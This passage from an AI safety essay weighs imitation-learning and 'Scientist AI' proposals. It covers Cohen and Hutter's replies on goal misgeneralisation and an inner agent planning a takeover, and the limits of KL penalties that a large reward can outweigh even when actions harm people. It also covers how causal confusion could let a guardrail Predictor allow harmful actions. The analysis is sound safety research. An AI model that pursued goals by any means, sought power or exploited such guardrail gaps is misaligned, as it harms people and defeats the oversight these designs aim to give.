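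Cohen and Hutter respond to a related argument, which they attribute to Krueger. The argument is that "achieve X" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one and pursue X by any means available, which would be a kind of goal misgeneralisation. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain its whole data set, and that it would be strange for it to imitate people in most contexts but plan perfectly in a few. They add that even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of success.

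Their reply is fairly convincing because human records contain plenty of evidence against perfect planning, whereas the CoinRun data contained no evidence against the wrong goal. It is less reassuring about narrower errors, such as the clinic's mistake about visits, where a wrong explanation can fit the records of ordinary human behaviour.

Other objections concern a goal-directed part that could arise inside the imitator and use the imitator's outputs to gain power. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would never have observed the imitator affecting the outside world. The simplest explanation of its experience would be that its choices affect only the computation it belongs to, so it would have no reason to plan a takeover. This defence relies on the same isolation that makes passive learners prone to causal confusion, so training the imitator through interaction to repair the confusion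 would weaken the defence.

An earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), offers an interactive alternative in which the imitator can ask its human demonstrator what to do, and needs to ask less and less often. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability has an upper limit when the imitator acts instead. This addresses the danger that one early mistake leads to completely different events. But their demonstrator chooses actions based on past interactions with the environment, so the result does not obviously cover a demonstrator with private knowledge, as in the box game.

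The argument about pure imitation also does not cover today's leading language models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all of these as reinforcement-learning agents with a penalty for departing from a purely predictive base model. The paper shows that this safeguard has limits when the base model is a Bayesian predictor. One difficulty is that the penalty measures how unusual an action is, not how harmful. If the base model gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000, a policy that always takes that action incurs a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A large enough reward can outweigh this penalty, even if the action harms people.

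### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would help people understand the world without acting as an agent in it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, released by the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in July 2026) develops the idea. The central component is a Predictor that estimates how likely a statement in ordinary language is to be true. It can forecast that a person will lie or that an agent will seek power, but it should not choose its forecasts for their effects. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as limiting a system's opportunities to act and its pursuit of goals while continuing to increase its intelligence.

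Bengio and colleagues exclude feedback from the Predictor's deployed outputs. Those outputs must not generate training data, and their results must not influence which future Predictors developers select. This rule would prevent the kind of selection that led Krueger's learners to make their own task easier.

The training data also separate facts from acts of communication, so "the treatment works" and "a blogger wrote that the treatment works" become different kinds of statement. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, this removes the Predictor's incentive to imitate undesirable text. It should also make common myths less misleading, and it might reduce self-delusion if the Predictor's own words count as something it said and not as evidence. But this separation doesn't supply causes that are missing from the data. An accurate medical record can show that patients recovered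 after a cheap treatment but omit that they were nearly well before it.

Causal confusion threatens this proposal more directly than Cohen and Hutter's, because people would use the Predictor to judge actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail for other AI agents. Deciding whether to block an action requires P(harm | do(action)), which records of what others did may not determine.

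Their design deals with such gaps through a Predictor that is meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which divides belief among the explanations that fit the data. Suppose two causal explanations fit equally well and were equally plausible beforehand. Under one, an action never causes harm, while under the other it causes harm 40% of the time. The Predictor should estimate the risk at 20%, and a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action. If a confused network had learned only the first explanation, it would estimate the risk at zero and the guardrail would allow the action.

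An ideal Predictor would therefore express its lack of causal knowledge as doubt, though it might block many harmless actions as a result. It is less clear that a trained network would come close to this ideal. Xun's small networks often followed a misleading correlation even when they also had experimental results. Bengio and colleagues' semi-formal arguments about accuracy and safety depend on a good approximation of the posterior, so confident causal errors would weaken them. A hospital that acted on the asthma forecast would harm its patients, even though such an error would not amount to a hidden agenda.

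The rule against feedback also makes some errors harder to correct, because the developers can't deploy the Predictor and train it on the consequences. They could presumably give it the results of experiments that other people had chosen and carried out. This would fill some gaps in its causal knowledge without rewarding it for the effects of its forecasts.

Forecasts that affect their own outcome remain difficult even for an honest Predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests, as one safeguard, restricting the system to counterfactual questions. In the loan example, the bank could ask how often an applicant would default if the bank ignored the forecast and charged the lowest interest rate. The right answer is 5%, but if the bank's records cover only the period after the forecasts settled, they show a default rate of 10%. To answer correctly, the Predictor would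 have to account for the effect of the higher interest rate on defaults.
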